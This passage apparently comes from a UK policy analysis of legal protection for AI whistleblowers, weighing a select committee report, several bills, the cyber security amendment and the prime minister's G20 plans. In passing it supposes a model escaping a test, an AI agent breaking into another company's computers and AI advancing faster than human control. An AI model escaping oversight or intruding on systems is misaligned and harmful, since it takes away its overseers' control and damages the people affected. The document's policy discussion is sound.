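- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt deployment
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models
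- inadequate liability and redress

In most of these areas, the government currently depends on the companies to say what is happening. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee disclosure of incidents, access to new models before release, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. An employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a company has left something out.

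New duties would not remove the regulator's dependence on insiders. If Parliament required AI companies to report serious incidents, a company could still decide that a model's escape from a test was not serious enough to count. The regulator would be unlikely to hear of it unless someone inside disagreed and spoke up. Independent verification has a similar weakness. Byrne later told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published work. A company may have good security reasons for redactions, but an evaluator who thought one concealed a danger would probably have no legal claim if the AI company retaliated.

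The committee's main ideas for legislation would also widen PIDA's reach without amending it. The committee suggests targeted laws against known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. If developers had a legal duty to prevent harm, an employee who reasonably believed that her company was neglecting an obvious danger could report a breach of that duty. For her to have an official recipient, ministers would have to name the body that enforced the duty as a prescribed person.

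Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a reply is due by 18 January 2027. That is ten days after the whistleblowing consultation closes, so ministers could easily answer the committee's tenth point by promising to consider it with the consultation responses. The reply may also be late, since the government took two months and six days to answer a September report on AI from another committee.

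### Other bills and reports

Several other proposals could carry protection for AI whistleblowers, but none seems to have been designed with them in mind.

The Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced an AI regulation bill in 2023. *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, his short summary dated February 2026, says the bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps between them, and would put principles such as safety, transparency and accountability into law. The summary does not mention whistleblowing, but the Authority would be a natural body to receive disclosures about AI, which would help it find gaps in regulation.

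Holmes argued again for a cross-sector bill in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to Westminster Brief, he described the government's approach as "wait-and-see, voluntary and so-called domain-specific". His bill is a private member's bill, so it faces the same obstacles as the bills for an Office of the Whistleblower.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had earlier proposed a duty on employers to investigate whistleblowers' reports, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the ten minute rule on 8 September 2026. It would ban developing, deploying or operating AI systems more capable than humans at virtually everything. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The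 bill was due a second reading on 13 November.

ControlAI, the campaign group behind the letter, has published a detailed draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Sobel's text may differ, but the draft gives a good idea of how a ban would affect whistleblowers. It would make intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by up to life in prison. PIDA already covers reports of crimes, so staff who reported such work would be protected without a special clause.

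The draft would also give internal warnings some legal weight. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would have to consider "any failure by the person to act on warnings, test results, or other indicators". A company could still ignore an engineer's email, but under this provision, which has no equivalent in PIDA, the email might later help to convict it.

Another provision, Section 22, might discourage people from coming forward. It would treat individuals who take part in the forbidden work as having committed the offence too, with a defence based on what they intended and could have known. An engineer who realised after six months what her team was building might worry that reporting it would amount to a confession. Any ban of this kind would need to make clear how prosecutors should treat insiders who report promptly.

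A ban on superintelligence would also not cover many ordinary safety failures. ControlAI's draft would require developers to take precautions against a model becoming able to design biological weapons without real human direction. The London engineer's model in the earlier example only helps an amateur make one, so it might not be covered. The draft's offence of giving false information applies only to information provided under its rules on monitoring and precautions, so it would apply to the company's false test result only if those rules had required the company to provide it.

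The **Cyber Security and Resilience Bill** is the only one of these bills that the government has promised to pass. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In a July 2026 debate, parliamentarians complained that it had an "AI-shaped hole in it", according to *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026).

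The government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with regulations and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as giving the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both descriptions could be accurate, because much will depend on the regulations.

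As described, the amendment concerns what the government can learn from companies and doesn't address how they treat their staff, but it could still help whistleblowers indirectly. If the regulations required AI companies to report incidents or cooperate with tests, PIDA would cover an employee who reported a breach. A power to inspect would also make tips more useful, since officials could act on them without first persuading the company to cooperate.

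An MP or peer could propose adding whistleblower protection to the bill while it is still in Parliament, but the amendment would have to fit the bill's subject. A clause protecting staff who report that an AI agent has broken into another company's computers would probably qualify, but one protecting staff who report that a model helps with biological weapons might not.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It wants a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, risk-based rules for others, and strong sanctions. The AI uses it cites include software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiling that disproportionately affects Black and Minority Ethnic prisoners.

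The committee's summary does not mention whistleblowers either. Many of the harms it describes, such as discrimination and misuse of personal data, often break existing law, so people who report them may already have some protection. They may have more trouble working out where to report. The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates them, so a single AI regulator would give whistleblowers a place to send reports, whatever its other powers.

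### International agreement first

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, mainly the chairs of other Commons committees. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute that described AI companies using AI to build their next models. The Institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham called this the start of "a new conversation", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

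Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI is a force for good. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

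Byrne told him that the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report. The principles do not include whistleblower protection, and the official statement mentions neither whistleblowers nor an AI bill. The omission is surprising because the second and third aims both depend on companies telling the truth about their models. An international agreement on whistleblowing would also be fairly easy to reach, since the EU and California already protect people who report some AI risks.

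Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that, when MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards sooner. He also acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. Ten days earlier, in its response to the human rights committee, the government had emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

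There are good reasons to seek agreement abroad on rules for testing or releasing AI models, but they are much weaker for whistleblower protection. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, so British rules on testing or release could push work elsewhere or fail to reach it. Britain can protect an engineer who works in London without anyone else's consent, as it has protected workers in other industries since 1999. It would not have to settle what counts as a safe model or restrict any company's products.

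### Which route is most promising

The timings in this table are rough estimates, based on how long similar measures have taken.

| Route | Likely timing | What it could cover | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI bill | 2028 or later, if ministers wait for the G20 summit | New safety duties, a regulator to receive reports, and protection for outside evaluators | Uncertain, because ministers have not committed themselves to a bill |
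| Private member's bill on AI | No realistic date | Whatever its sponsor chooses | Very low without government support |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 2027 | Probably only disclosures connected with cyber security | Low if ministers oppose it, good if they accept it |
| Act changing employment law after the consultation | 2028, or sooner for a short bill | Workers in every industry, with AI risks added to PIDA's list | Moderate, because ministers are already considering it |
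| Orders under existing powers | Within months of a decision | New official recipients and more protected groups, but no new kinds of wrongdoing | Good if ministers choose to act |

A government AI bill is the slowest option but could do the most, because one law could set the rules, create the regulator and protect people who report breaches. The Employment Rights Act 2025 became law 14 months after it was introduced. If ministers waited for the November 2027 summit and then consulted on a bill of similar size, it might not pass until 2029, when the next general election is due. A change of government could then end the project.

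An amendment to the cyber bill would be faster, but ministers could reject it. In 2025 they rejected the Lords amendment on an employer duty because they wanted to consider whistleblowing as a whole. They could give the same reason now, and it would be more persuasive because the consultation is still open. Campaigners might do better to ask for something small, such as an official recipient for disclosures about AI incidents, which would support the purpose of the government's own amendment.

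Employment law covers the widest range of industries, and using it would avoid having to define a frontier developer. Ministers have already asked the relevant question about PIDA's list. But they have promised only a response, due in 2027, and AI is a small part of the consultation. A change to PIDA would also not cover Northern Ireland.

These routes would do little for staff at an AI company's headquarters in California, because British employment law generally protects people who work in Britain. A British regulator could still receive their information. If the cyber bill's new powers extend to companies abroad, an engineer in San Francisco could prompt a British inspection but would have to rely on Californian or US federal law for protection when her employer found out.

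Ministers could use more than one route. They could make orders in 2027 to name an official recipient for disclosures and protect outside evaluators, then add AI risks to the list of wrongdoing in the next suitable employment bill. Neither step would need to wait for the Manchester Compact, and a later AI bill could build on both.
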